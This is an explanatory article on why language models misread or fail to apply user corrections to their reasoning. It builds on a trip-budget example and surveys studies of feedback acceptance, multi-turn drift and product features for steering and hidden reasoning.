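# How language models misread corrections to their reasoning, and how interactive systems recover

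## What does a user change when correcting a model's reasoning?

A language model generates text piece by piece, and most current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Users often notice a mistake in the steps or the answer and try to fix it by sending a follow-up message, rewriting the faulty text, or interrupting the model while it is still generating. A correction is any such action meant to change the model's reasoning. Corrections can fail. The model may continue as before, change the wrong step, introduce errors into correct steps, or base later answers on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted.

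A trip budget shows how much can go wrong with very little text. A user asks what a trip will cost, with the hotel at 120 a night and meals at 40 a night. The model writes four lines:

1. The trip lasts 3 nights.
2. Hotel: 3 × 120 = 360.
3. Meals: 3 × 40 = 120.
4. Total: 360 + 120 = 480.

The user answers "four, not three". The trip lasts four nights, so the right total is 4 × (120 + 40) = 640.

### Chain of thought and context

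The four lines are a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) recounts how researchers found that models did much better on complex tasks when the prompt included worked solutions to similar problems. A simple cue also worked, even without the examples. Developers went on to train models on step-by-step text that the models had generated themselves, and later built "reasoning models" that write such text unprompted. On mathematical questions, the chains of thought from one small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, average over 15,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), so finding one wrong number can be hard. *ReTrace* does not claim that the written steps accurately describe the computation inside the model. A user who corrects a step changes text that the model will read, but may or may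 not change whatever caused the error.

Context is all the text a model reads when it generates its next words, including its own earlier output. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given everything before it, P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). The software picks one token, appends it to the context and runs the model again. Line 1 of the budget is therefore input to line 2. Once the context contains "3 nights", the most likely way to continue "Hotel:" is "3 × 120", and the 360 that follows becomes input to the total. Any wrong text in the context is part of the same input as the correct text.

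That influence is strong, but a model can overcome it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes reasoning in which the model checks intermediate results and abandons approaches that fail. The abandoned reasoning stays in the context, next to the reasoning that replaces it.

*In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from small models that old errors left in the dialogue hurt performance even after they have been repaired. The models received the repaired response either as a new message below the full dialogue, old errors included, or as clean text to continue from. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 61.1% after nine rounds with the old dialogue in place and 69.1% without it. For Gemma-3-4b-it the gap was much smaller, 51.6% against 53.2%. Because one condition used a new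 message and the other a continuation, the old errors may not account for the whole gap.

A further test by the same group comes closer to isolating the effect of the dialogue history. On logic puzzles, they compared the full dialogue with only the problem, the latest response and the latest feedback. The full history helped models keep cells that were already right, but it made Gemma and Llama worse at fixing errors not mentioned in the feedback. Choi and colleagues conjecture that the models copy from their earlier text, which would explain both effects. They tested no closed commercial models, so the size of the effect in the large systems of 2026 is unknown.

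### Message, direct edit, interruption

A message correction adds a new chat turn at the end of the context and leaves everything above it unchanged. Choi and colleagues write the response as yₜ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ₋₁, fₜ₋₁), where M is the model, x the original request, each y an earlier response and each f a piece of feedback. In the trip budget, y₀ is the four lines ending in 480 and f₀ is "four, not three". The model reads all of this, including the three 3s and the wrong total, and has to determine which part of y₀ the feedback refers to.

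In a direct edit, the user changes the model's own text and the model continues from there. The user replaces 3 with 4 in line 1 and deletes lines 2 to 4, so the model continues from "The trip lasts 4 nights" and has no 3 left to copy. But the user must know the right value and which lines depend on it. If the user changes line 1 but forgets to delete line 2, the model continues from a text in which the trip lasts 4 nights but the hotel costs 3 × 120.

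An interruption is a correction that arrives while the model is still generating. If the user catches the mistake at line 2, the model hasn't yet written the meals line or the total, so there is less to repair. The software around the model determines what happens to the half-finished text, and this varies between products.

### What commercial products allow in late 2026

Any chat product lets users send messages, but letting them interrupt the model is newer. This feature has spread quickly, especially in tools for programmers. Replit, a coding service with an AI agent, offers two buttons for a follow-up sent while the agent works. According to Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages*, "Steer", the default, sends the message into the active turn, while "Queue" holds it until that turn ends. GitHub's *Steering and queueing* describes the same choice for developers who build on its Copilot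 assistant, where a steering message enters the agent's current turn without aborting it.

*Using GPT-6* lists "a correction or a change in requirements" among the uses of OpenAI's equivalent feature. The feature works only with the GPT-6 family and through the company's API, the channel by which other software calls its models. According to OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering*, the API queues the user's update, finishes the piece of output in progress, and then starts a continuation that includes the update. It does not rewrite output already sent or undo earlier actions. Its acknowledgement means that the update is in the queue, but the model may not have acted on it yet. A user who sends a correction at line 2 of the budget could still receive a finished 480 before the continuation begins.

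ChatGPT users got a similar feature in the GPT-5 generation. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* reported an "Update" button that let users add context or corrections without a restart, mainly for GPT-5 Pro and the Deep Research tool. GPT-5.4 Thinking also showed a plan at the start so that users could redirect it during the response. Since October 7, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 in ChatGPT can begin answering while it continues to think or use tools. A user who asks for a trip budget may therefore see a number before the model has finished reasoning.

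Users of the large hosted products effectively cannot edit a model's reasoning directly, because these products do not show the raw text. Anthropic returns at most a summary, and for its recent models it returns even that only if the developer asks. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it. Anthropic sends the full reasoning as an encrypted copy, which developers must return unchanged. If a developer types new text into the empty field where the reasoning would appear, Anthropic's server ignores it. Asking the model to write its internal reasoning into the visible answer may not help either, since several Claude models can refuse such requests.

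OpenAI does not expose raw reasoning tokens, according to its guide to reasoning models, but developers can request a summary. The hidden tokens still take up room in the context. By default, the GPT-5.6 models also reread available reasoning from earlier turns, while older models read only the current turn's reasoning. A user can therefore correct a visible budget while a hidden assumption, such as "3 nights", still influences the next answer.

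Editing the visible conversation does not reliably change the hidden reasoning behind it. From GPT-6.2 on, if a developer edits earlier content, OpenAI drops the hidden reasoning that came after the edit, but this rule does not cover reasoning that came before it. The hidden work behind the budget precedes the visible budget, so a developer who changes the visible 3 to a 4 would seem to leave the hidden 3 in place, at least on models that carry reasoning forward. OpenAI presents the removal of reasoning as a safeguard against distillation, the training of one model on another's output, which has little to do with corrections.

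Users can edit a model's finished text or, if they have access to it, the model's reasoning. ChatGPT's Pages feature, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, lets people rewrite a finished document by hand or ask ChatGPT to revise it, but doesn't let them edit the reasoning behind it. People who run a model themselves can access its reasoning too. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return the raw chain of thought from gpt-oss, the company's models with downloadable weights, and adds that its hosted models will not offer this for the time being. Research prototypes that let users edit reasoning steps, such as Hippo (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Interactive Reasoning*), also depend on access to the raw chain of thought. Choi and colleagues faced the same limit in their experiments, since most commercial providers do not let outsiders continue generation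 from an edited text.

In late 2026, users usually correct a model's reasoning by sending a message or interrupting it, often after reading a summary of the reasoning or only the answer. A summary of the budget reasoning might read "worked out the cost of a three-night stay". If the user then corrects the "three", they are referring to a phrase the reasoning model never read, and the model has to work out which of the three 3s in its own reasoning they mean.

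### The five tasks inside a correction

To turn the correction "four, not three" into 640, a person or system must find the part of the reasoning it refers to, interpret the change, apply it, propagate it (carry it through to every later step that depends on the corrected one), and leave everything else alone. Each row of the table shows what happens when one of these tasks goes wrong.

| Task | What it takes in the budget | What a failure looks like | Total |
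|---|---|---|---|
| Find the place | Connect "three" with the nights in line 1 | The model counts four meals and leaves the nights at three | 520 |
| Interpret the change | Replace 3 with 4 | The model adds four nights to the three | 1,120 |
| Apply it | Write 4 in line 1 | The model ignores the correction | 480 |
| Propagate it | Redo lines 2, 3 and 4 | The hotel line changes and the meals line does not | 600 |
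| Leave the rest alone | Keep the rates at 120 and 40 | The hotel rate becomes 130 in the rewrite | 680 |

The 1,120 looks less silly if the user had just been talking about extending the stay, since "four, not three" could well mean four more nights. A three-word correction depends heavily on the rest of the conversation for its meaning. A model can also politely acknowledge that the trip has four nights and then print the old total of 480.

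When a user edits a line directly, the model doesn't have to do the first three tasks, because the user has found the line, knows what the change means and makes it by hand. The lines above the edit stay as they were because the model does not regenerate them, so the model only has to propagate the change. With a message or an interruption, the model has to do all five tasks, though after an interruption there may be fewer finished lines to repair.

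Researchers rarely measure the five tasks separately. Choi and colleagues distinguish three failures: the model changes correct content to incorrect content, ignores the feedback and repeats its mistake, or makes the local change but then produces new errors further on. The first is a failure to leave the rest alone, and the third is roughly a failure to propagate the change. Ignored feedback covers everything else, so it includes both looking in the wrong place and not attempting the correction. Their logic-puzzle feedback also makes the place to change about as easy to find as possible, because it names the cell and the value, as in "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". Real users often write something more like "four, not three", so results from such explicit feedback probably understate how often models look in the wrong place.

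Numbering the steps is a simple aid. *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025) proposes a prompt that makes the model label each step, so that a user can ask for a change to step 3 by number. The prompt also tells the model to recalculate the later steps that logically depend on the change and to modify nothing else. These two rules conflict when it is unclear which steps depend on the change. In arithmetic the dependence is clear, because lines 2 and 3 contain the number of nights and line 4 adds them up. It is a matter of judgment in Yoo's example, a nine-step plan for treating minority dialects fairly. When step 4 was changed, the model rewrote steps 5 to 9. When step 7 was later changed to add native speakers as evaluators, the model rewrote only that step. It is debatable whether step 8 should have changed too, since it deals with designing the evaluation together with the affected communities. Yoo does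 not report how often models follow either rule.

### Misreadings and other failures

A misreading is a difference between what the user's correction meant and what the model took it to mean. In the table, the totals 520 and 1,120 come from misreadings, because the model acted on an idea the user did not have. The other totals can follow from a correct reading, but the total alone does not always show whether they did. For example, if the total is 600 and line 1 now has 4 nights while only the meals line still has 3, the model understood the correction but did not apply it everywhere. If line 1 still has 3, the model may have taken the user to mean a fourth hotel night without meals, which is a misreading. A person who can see the four lines can tell these cases apart, but if the chain of thought is hidden, they may have only the total.

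A model can also understand a correction and decline to make the change. Suppose the user had earlier pasted a booking confirmation for three nights. The model might answer that the user wants four nights but the booking covers three, and leave the total at 480. An ignored correction would give the same total but call for a different response. Repeating "four, not three" more clearly would not help here, because the user and the model disagree about the booking.

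A model can also interpret a correction correctly and then reason badly. Suppose it changes line 1 to 4 nights and redoes every line, but writes 4 × 120 = 460, for a total of 620. This is not a failure to propagate the correction, because no old value has survived, and asking the model to confirm that it understood "four nights" would not have caught the error. Outside arithmetic, these failures are harder to tell apart. Choi and colleagues note that new errors after a local fix may look like a lack of reasoning ability, but their comparison of full and shortened histories suggests that the old dialogue also contributes.

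The user's correction may be wrong. If the trip does last three nights and the user has miscounted, a model that changes the budget from 480 to 640 has done all five tasks properly but replaced a correct figure with a wrong one. An experimenter who checks only whether the model adopted the correction would still count this as a success.

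## How often do models fail to apply a correct correction?

Experimenters who count failed corrections need to make sure the corrections are right, since a model that rejects a wrong one has not failed. Most researchers do this by simulating the user with software that has the answer key. This lets them test thousands of corrections cheaply, but the simulated users know more than most real ones.

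### Three failures and three ratios

Choi and colleagues used logic-grid puzzles to count their three kinds of failure (broken content, ignored corrections and new errors further on). Each puzzle gives clues about who lives where in a row of two to six houses, and the solver fills in a grid with each resident's name, favourite drink and so on. Each puzzle has only one solution, so every cell is either right or wrong. The group used 573 of the 1,000 puzzles in ZebraLogic, a public collection, and the ones they left out were mainly the easiest.

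A constraint-solving program played the user. After each answer, it named up to four wrong cells and gave the right value for each. Choi and colleagues then compared each answer with the one before it, using three ratios:

- The correctness-preserving ratio (CPR) is the share of correct cells that are still correct in the next answer.
- The feedback acceptance ratio (FAR) is the share of cells named in the correction that are right in the next answer.
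- The correction-through-reasoning ratio (CTRR) is the share of wrong cells the user did not mention that are nevertheless right in the next answer.

Suppose a model has 8 of 12 cells right, and the user corrects 2 of the 4 wrong ones. In its next answer, the model keeps 7 of the 8 correct cells, fixes 1 of the 2 cells the user named, and fixes 1 of the 2 the user did not mention. CPR is 7/8 = 0.875, FAR is 1/2 = 0.5 and CTRR is 1/2 = 0.5. Multiplying each ratio by the size of its group gives the new number of correct cells:

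0.875 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 + 1 + 1 = 9

Accuracy has risen from 8 correct cells to 9, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss both the broken cell and the ignored correction.

The ratios also apply to the trip budget, where all four lines depend on the wrong number of nights. Suppose the user corrects line 1, and the model fixes the hotel line but not the meals line, so its total of 600 is still wrong. FAR is 1, because the model fixed the line the user named. CTRR is 1/3, because it fixed only one of the other three lines.

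CTRR matches the third failure only loosely. It drops when the model leaves an unmentioned error in place, but if the model makes a correct cell wrong while working out the consequences of a correction, CPR drops instead.

### Ten turns of logic puzzles

Choi and colleagues ran three small models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-3-4b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) for ten turns, including the first answer. CPR stayed above 0.9 throughout, and for Gemma and Llama it rose over the conversation. FAR and CTRR declined, with FAR falling most sharply between turns 5 and 9. CTRR ended below 0.1, so by then the models were fixing fewer than one in ten of the errors the user had not pointed out.

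On a grid with 30 correct cells, even a CPR of 0.9 would mean that the model breaks three of them in a single turn, while the simulated user corrects at most four wrong ones per turn.

FAR stayed fairly high for Qwen but fell further for Gemma and Llama in later turns. Choi and colleagues attribute this difference partly to post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions. Compared with the other models, Llama fixed more errors that the corrections didn't mention, but it also broke more correct cells and accepted fewer corrections. The researchers had given Llama an extra instruction to redo its reasoning step by step, since it often returned only a finished table. That may be why it both fixed and broke more cells.

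Some of the fall in FAR could be a selection effect. If the models fix the easy cells early, most of the errors left at turn 8 have already survived several rounds. The growing dialogue is another possible cause, but when the group removed the earlier history, the effect on FAR varied from model to model.

By the last turn, Gemma had solved 77.1% of the puzzles, Qwen 69.0% and Llama 65.2%. A model could have solved all of them by copying in every value it received and leaving the other cells alone, because the simulated user supplied four correct values in each of nine rounds, enough to fill the largest grid's 36 cells.

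Most of Gemma's and Qwen's unsolved puzzles were probably close to finished, since Gemma got 95.9% of all its cells right and Qwen got 93.5%. Llama got only 71.8% right, perhaps partly because the scoring software could not read some of its answers. If a model failed to produce a readable table in 30 attempts, Choi and colleagues counted the answer as wrong and left it out of the three ratios. The ratios may therefore be somewhat better than a user would experience.

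Larger models made faster progress. After four rounds, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had solved 69.1% of the puzzles and Gemma-3-27b-it 48.2%, while the small models had solved between 22.5% and 27.1%. Four rounds supply at most 16 values and many grids need more, so the unsolved shares aren't failure rates. FAR also fell less in the larger models, which Choi and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. It still fell in Llama 70B, and they suspect the decline could be clearer in longer conversations. They ran the large models only once, for five turns.

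### Corrections that leave more work to the model

When a correction includes the right value, the model can copy it. Choi and colleagues also tried corrections that left the value out. For example, the user would say that Alice doesn't live in House 1 without saying who does. After five rounds of these corrections, Qwen had solved 1.7% of the puzzles, compared with 35.6% when the user supplied the values, and Gemma had solved 1.0%, compared with 42.1%. Most of the models' progress when given the values had evidently come from copying them.

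For mathematics and science questions, the group used a different simulated user, GPT-5-mini, which could see the correct answer. It pointed out the earliest serious mistake and suggested a fix without revealing the final answer. The table gives the share of GPQA questions each small model had answered correctly at the start and after nine rounds.

| Model | First answer | After nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
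| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 5.6% | 27.0% |

Every model left more than half the questions unsolved. Much of the improvement came from the suggested fix. When GPT-5-mini identified the faulty part but did not explain how to fix it, Qwen reached only 15.9% and Gemma 11.1%.

On MATH-hard, a set of difficult competition problems, the same models did much better, ending between 75.6% and 86.2% with full feedback. But on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics contest, nine rounds of feedback raised Qwen's score only from 3.3% to 10.0%. A wrong answer on either benchmark could mean that the model failed to take in the correction or that it lacked the ability to solve the problem. The puzzle corrections that include values largely avoid this ambiguity.

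The mathematics and science scores also don't show when a model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one in a later turn. They are cumulative, so a question counts as solved if the model answers it correctly in any turn.

### Feedback Friction

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models under conditions that should have made corrections easy to use. One model, the solver, attempts a problem. If its answer is wrong, a second model, the feedback generator, compares the attempt with the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full solution. It then explains the mistake without revealing the answer, and software masks the answer if it appears in the feedback. The solver tries again with all its earlier attempts and feedback in view, for up to ten rounds.

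In one example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 on Tuesday and 2 more on Wednesday. The solver correctly calculates that he has 35 left after Tuesday, but then subtracts 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback generator points out that the 2 should be subtracted from 35, and the solver then answers 33.

The solvers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models with up to 128 expert subnetworks, all from late 2024 or early 2025. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the best feedback. The nine tasks covered mathematics, science, factual knowledge and multiplication.

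All the solvers improved, mostly in the first two to four rounds. They then levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call the target accuracy, the score of an ideal solver that makes full use of the feedback. This target allows for cases where the feedback was poor. After ten rounds, even the best solvers were 15–25% below the target on the 2024 AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Both Claude models came close to perfect on five-digit multiplication. When the task replaced ordinary arithmetic with the rules of base 16, no solver got above 20%.

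Better feedback raised scores much further. When the only feedback was that its answer was wrong, Llama 4 Maverick reached about 47% on the AIME and 86% on GPQA. With explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, it reached 73.3% and 96.5%. The GPQA scores are not comparable with those of Choi and colleagues, who made the questions much harder by removing the multiple-choice options.

Jiang and colleagues then looked at the problems the two Claude models still had wrong after ten rounds, using another model, o4-mini, to sort them by cause. o4-mini's labels matched those of two human annotators in 96% of the cases they checked. The table shows the share of these problems that o4-mini attributed to feedback resistance, meaning that the solver failed to use clear and accurate feedback.

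| Task | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.7 with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge and reasoning in many subjects) | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 72.4% | 71.7% |
| GPQA | 100% | 85.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 100% |

These figures cover only the problems Claude never corrected, so they do not mean that it failed to apply 63% to 100% of the feedback it received. Some also rest on few cases. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, and 85.7% on GPQA is what six problems out of seven would give. Most of the other errors came from poor feedback. On MMLU Pro, o4-mini attributed around 30% of the uncorrected problems to the feedback, even though the feedback generator had the right answer.

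"Resistance" is also a debatable term, because it covers any solver that gets good feedback and still fails, including one that understands the feedback but cannot carry out the next step. That kind of failure seems quite likely in AIME problems, where the solver must finish a long calculation without being told the answer.

The multiple-choice tasks provide stronger evidence that models ignore feedback. An MMLU question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt, even by guessing. Jiang and colleagues expected that this might inflate the scores, but solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options after feedback had marked them wrong.

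### Why the models did not use the feedback

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations. One was that models resist corrections about subjects that appear often in their training data. The group used monthly Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of familiarity and found no consistent pattern in how Llama 3.3 responded. Models were also not noticeably more resistant on problems that needed more reasoning steps. The questions that one model kept getting wrong after feedback mostly differed from those another kept getting wrong. Sending the feedback as separate chat turns instead of one long prompt made little difference.

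Confidence did predict resistance. To measure it, the group ran a model 50 times on the same input and sorted the results by final answer. They then calculated the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ P(Cᵢ) log P(Cᵢ)

Here P(Cᵢ) is the estimated probability of the i-th group of answers. If all 50 runs of the trip budget ended in 480, H would be 0, which counts as high confidence. If 480 and 640 were equally likely, H would be log 2, or about 0.69. The group compared this with the share of initially wrong problems that the model later solved:

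(final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

For Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, this share was close to zero at low entropy and rose to between 0.4 and 0.8 at higher entropy. These models were much more likely to benefit from feedback when they wavered between answers.

This result may be partly circular. The group defines the 50 runs as taking place after the model has read the feedback. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times at that point has already ignored the correction, so its low entropy would describe the resistance as much as explain it. The group did not report this analysis for Claude and says it has no definitive explanation of the mechanism.

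The solvers were also asked whether they understood the feedback and whether they would update their view of the problem. More than 95% of the answers to each question were yes. The same models then repeated their mistakes, so an acknowledgement is poor evidence that the next answer will be right.

Because the solvers kept repeating themselves, Jiang and colleagues tried to make their answers more varied. They first raised the temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, by 0.15 every round. The answers became more varied, but hardly any more of them were correct. Generating 25 answers per round and discarding those that matched an earlier wrong answer worked better, but the two Llama 4 models in this test still fell short of the target accuracy on every task. This filtering also needs many more runs per correction and requires certainty that the earlier answers were wrong.

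### Corrections from real conversations

Researchers disagree about whether feedback from ordinary users helps models. In 2025, Yuhan Liu and colleagues found that responses a model wrote from scratch scored better than responses it had revised using such feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring was at fault.

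One experiment used 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from ShareLM, an open collection of conversations between people and models. The feedback included corrections, complaints, repeated requests, and questions such as "Are you sure?". For each piece, a model rewrote the original response twice, once with the user's feedback and once with only a general instruction to improve it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged whether each rewrite resolved the user's issue.

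Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Many of these successes needed no correction, since Gemini would have resolved most of the issues after any request to try again. Even with feedback, Gemini left 11% of issues unresolved and Qwen left 47%.

Feedback occasionally seems to have led Gemini to fail where it would otherwise have succeeded. Gemini resolved the issue only with feedback in 215 of the 1,000 conversations, but the overall gain was 19 points, or about 190 conversations. In perhaps 25 conversations, then, it must have resolved the issue without feedback and failed with it. This estimate is rough because the percentages are rounded.

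The group also planted errors in 500 good responses to difficult questions, mostly in programming, mathematics and logic, using four types of error for each response. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every account. A model then wrote three versions of the user's complaint, following instructions to make them short, casual and slightly lazy. The table shows how often the rewriting models fixed the planted error.

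| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The two middle rows come from a smaller sample of the questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also give somewhat lower figures for Qwen elsewhere, 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the full correction, but the gain is similar.

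Like the small models in Choi and colleagues' study, Qwen benefited far more from an explanation of the fix than from being told only that it was wrong. The latter sometimes made performance worse: when the planted error swapped a cause and its effect, it lowered Gemini's success rate from 84.8% to 79.6%. A model that isn't told what the error is may look for it in the wrong place.

The results from real conversations are less certain than those for planted errors. Human annotators checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, and agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real conversations. Real users often don't describe a correct answer in their feedback, so the judge could check only whether a rewrite addressed the complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat these figures as an approximation. The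 annotators also said they could not rule out new errors in the rewrites, so the study provides little evidence about whether rewrites broke content that had been correct.

The judge's weaknesses are central to the dispute with Liu and colleagues. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro only to choose the better of two rewrites of a real response, it chose the one Gemini Flash wrote without feedback in 55.4% of cases and the one written with feedback in 32.5%. In the 215 conversations where only the rewrite with feedback resolved the issue, it chose that rewrite 34% of the time. The group found signs that the judge is biased towards polished style over corrected content, which would explain why earlier comparisons made feedback look useless.

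This argument has a weakness, because the same model supplied both verdicts. If it judged that one rewrite resolved the issue but preferred the other, either verdict could be wrong, especially on the real conversations, where human annotators often disagreed with it. The planted errors are a better test. On those, the judge picked the only corrected version from Gemini Flash in 54.6% of cases, so it still often chose wrongly.

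Gemini 3 Flash is the most recent correcting model in these three studies. It failed on 4.4% of planted errors when given a full correction, a much lower rate than any of the small models achieved. But its task was simpler than a conversation. It revised each response once, from a prompt that put the feedback under its own heading with an instruction to use it. It did not have to recognise a chat message as a correction or keep track of nine earlier ones. None of the three groups tested GPT-6, so their results do not show how often the largest systems of late 2026 fail over a long exchange.

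### What simulated users leave out

A simulated user with the answer key can name the wrong cell or faulty step and repeat the correction as many times as needed. A person reading a trip budget may notice only that the total looks too low. They might complain about the hotel price when the real mistake is the number of nights, or give up after the second wrong total. The puzzle corrections therefore mainly test whether a model can apply a clear instruction and use it in further reasoning.

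Simulated users also have no preferences. The benchmarks of Choi and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues have fixed answers, which makes scoring possible but excludes corrections that depend on what a particular user wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues started with feedback from real users but also removed any that would not apply to everyone asking the same question. Their example is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Only 47.9% of the feedback passed this filter.

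"Four, not three" would probably have failed it as well, since the length of the trip is a fact about one traveller. More than half of the real feedback was apparently personal in this way, and these studies do not measure how often models misread it. Models could well misread it more often than feedback on factual errors, because they cannot check their interpretation against what they know about the world.

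The users in the ShareLM data never saw the new rewrites, either. The judge decided whether an issue was resolved, but the user who complained might have disagreed or wanted something the message did not express.

Choi and colleagues asked 15 researchers to correct summaries that Gemma-3-27b-it had written of papers they already knew well. After working with messages alone, participants complained that the model repeated mistakes they had already corrected, changed parts they had not mentioned, and undid edits they had accepted. CPR and FAR measure these same failures, but in this study Choi and colleagues collected ratings and comments and did not count how often each failure happened.

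Participants also found sending messages much more tiring than editing the text themselves. The model rewrote the entire summary after every message, so they had to reread it all to see what else had changed. Users have to reread even when a model preserves well over 90% of its correct content, because the errors it introduces are not marked.

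## Why does one misread correction affect later turns?

A misread correction affects later turns because the model writes its wrong interpretation into its answer, which becomes part of the context for every later message. The gap between what the user wants and what the model is working on can then grow over several turns, a problem called drift. An ignored correction can do less lasting damage, because the user sees the old answer again and can repeat the message.

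### One misreading over four turns

Suppose the user answers the 480 budget with "four, not three", and the model takes this to mean four days of meals. The conversation could then go like this:

| Turn | The user writes | The user means | The model's response | Model's total | Right total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "four, not three" | Four nights | Keeps three nights, counts four days of meals | 520 | 640 |
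| 2 | "parking is 10 a night" | Add 4 × 10 | Adds 3 × 10 | 550 | 680 |
| 3 | "still one short" | A night is missing | Adds a fifth day of meals | 590 | 680 |
| 4 | "for the hotel too" | Count the fourth night for the hotel | Raises the hotel to five nights, to match the meals | 830 | 680 |

The model understands the parking message in turn 2 but multiplies by the wrong number of nights. In turn 3, the user notices that the total is too low. The model changes the meals line again because that line changed after the last complaint. This adds one day of meals and raises the total by 40. The user then reasonably points out that the hotel needs the extra night as well. Because the meals line now covers five days, the model sets the hotel to five nights. The budget was 160 too low at the start and is now 150 too high, although nothing the user wrote was false.

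Short corrections work only if the user and the model are referring to the same thing. From turn 1 onwards, they are referring to different things, and the user has no reason to suspect this until the totals stop making sense.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) distinguishes the record of a conversation from the working state, which is the assistant's accumulated interpretation of what the user wants. In one example, an assistant asks a traveller when they would like to fly, and the traveller answers, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant misreads the answer, so the record contains the traveller's words, but the working state contains a requirement that the flight leave before 6 p.m.

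When a system treats each interpretation as a constraint that rules out some possibilities, a misreading can rule out the flight the traveller wants. Later constraints can only narrow the remaining options, so every flight the assistant proposes will be wrong until the bad constraint is removed. The assistant can't tell from a rejection which constraint is wrong. Similarly, in the trip budget example, "three nights" rules out every four-night trip.

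Language models are less rigid than this. An ordinary chat model keeps no explicit list of constraints and infers what the user wants from the context each time it answers, so it can recover by reading "four, not three" correctly at turn 3. But by then the context contains several lines of arithmetic supporting three nights and only one ambiguous three-word message supporting four. In products that carry hidden reasoning forward, the user may never see some of those lines.

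### Requests that arrive in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), the largest study of models getting lost in conversation, split 600 complete instructions into small pieces. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The study included no corrections. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to stockpile 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready, and later messages supply the numbers.

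The six tasks were programming, database queries, calls to other software, school mathematics, captions for tables, and summaries of long documents. Fifteen models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted each instruction ten times in each format, producing over 200,000 conversations. On average, they scored 39% lower when they received the instruction in pieces. The scoring was fairly generous, since a model could make several attempts and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

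The rewording did not cause the loss, since the models kept 95.1% of their original score when they received the same pieces as a bulleted list in one message. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to hurt performance. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. Their responses were 33% longer on average, and Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer responses contain more assumptions, which a model may later confuse with the user's requirements.

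They divided the loss in performance into two parts, aptitude and unreliability. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over the ten runs of an instruction, so it measures what the model can do on a good run. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. When the instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

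This division partly reflects how the scores work. On four of the six tasks, each run scores either 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in three of its ten runs therefore gets 100 for both aptitude and unreliability, and so does a model that solves it in seven. As a result, a large fall in the success rate can appear entirely as an increase in unreliability.

However, a simpler measure supports the idea that the ability survives. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how often models succeed on a single try with how often they succeed at least once in eight tries. When information arrived piece by piece, the first figure fell by more than 20% and the second by less than 7%. When the user corrected wrong information, they fell by 10% and 2%. The models could still solve most of the problems, but the earlier conversation made them less likely to answer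 correctly on any one try.

As one remedy, Laban and Hayashi lowered the temperature to 0. This made single-message answers much more consistent, but the gap between good and bad runs in conversation stayed at around 30 points. They also tried having the user restate all the earlier information, either in every message or in one extra message at the end. The table gives average scores on the four right-or-wrong tasks.

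| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The complete instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a full restatement | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The restatement gave the models the same information as the single message in the second row. The main difference was the conversation before it, which evidently lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by about 18 points and GPT-4o's by about 14. Laban and Hayashi therefore advise users to gather their requirements and start a new chat.

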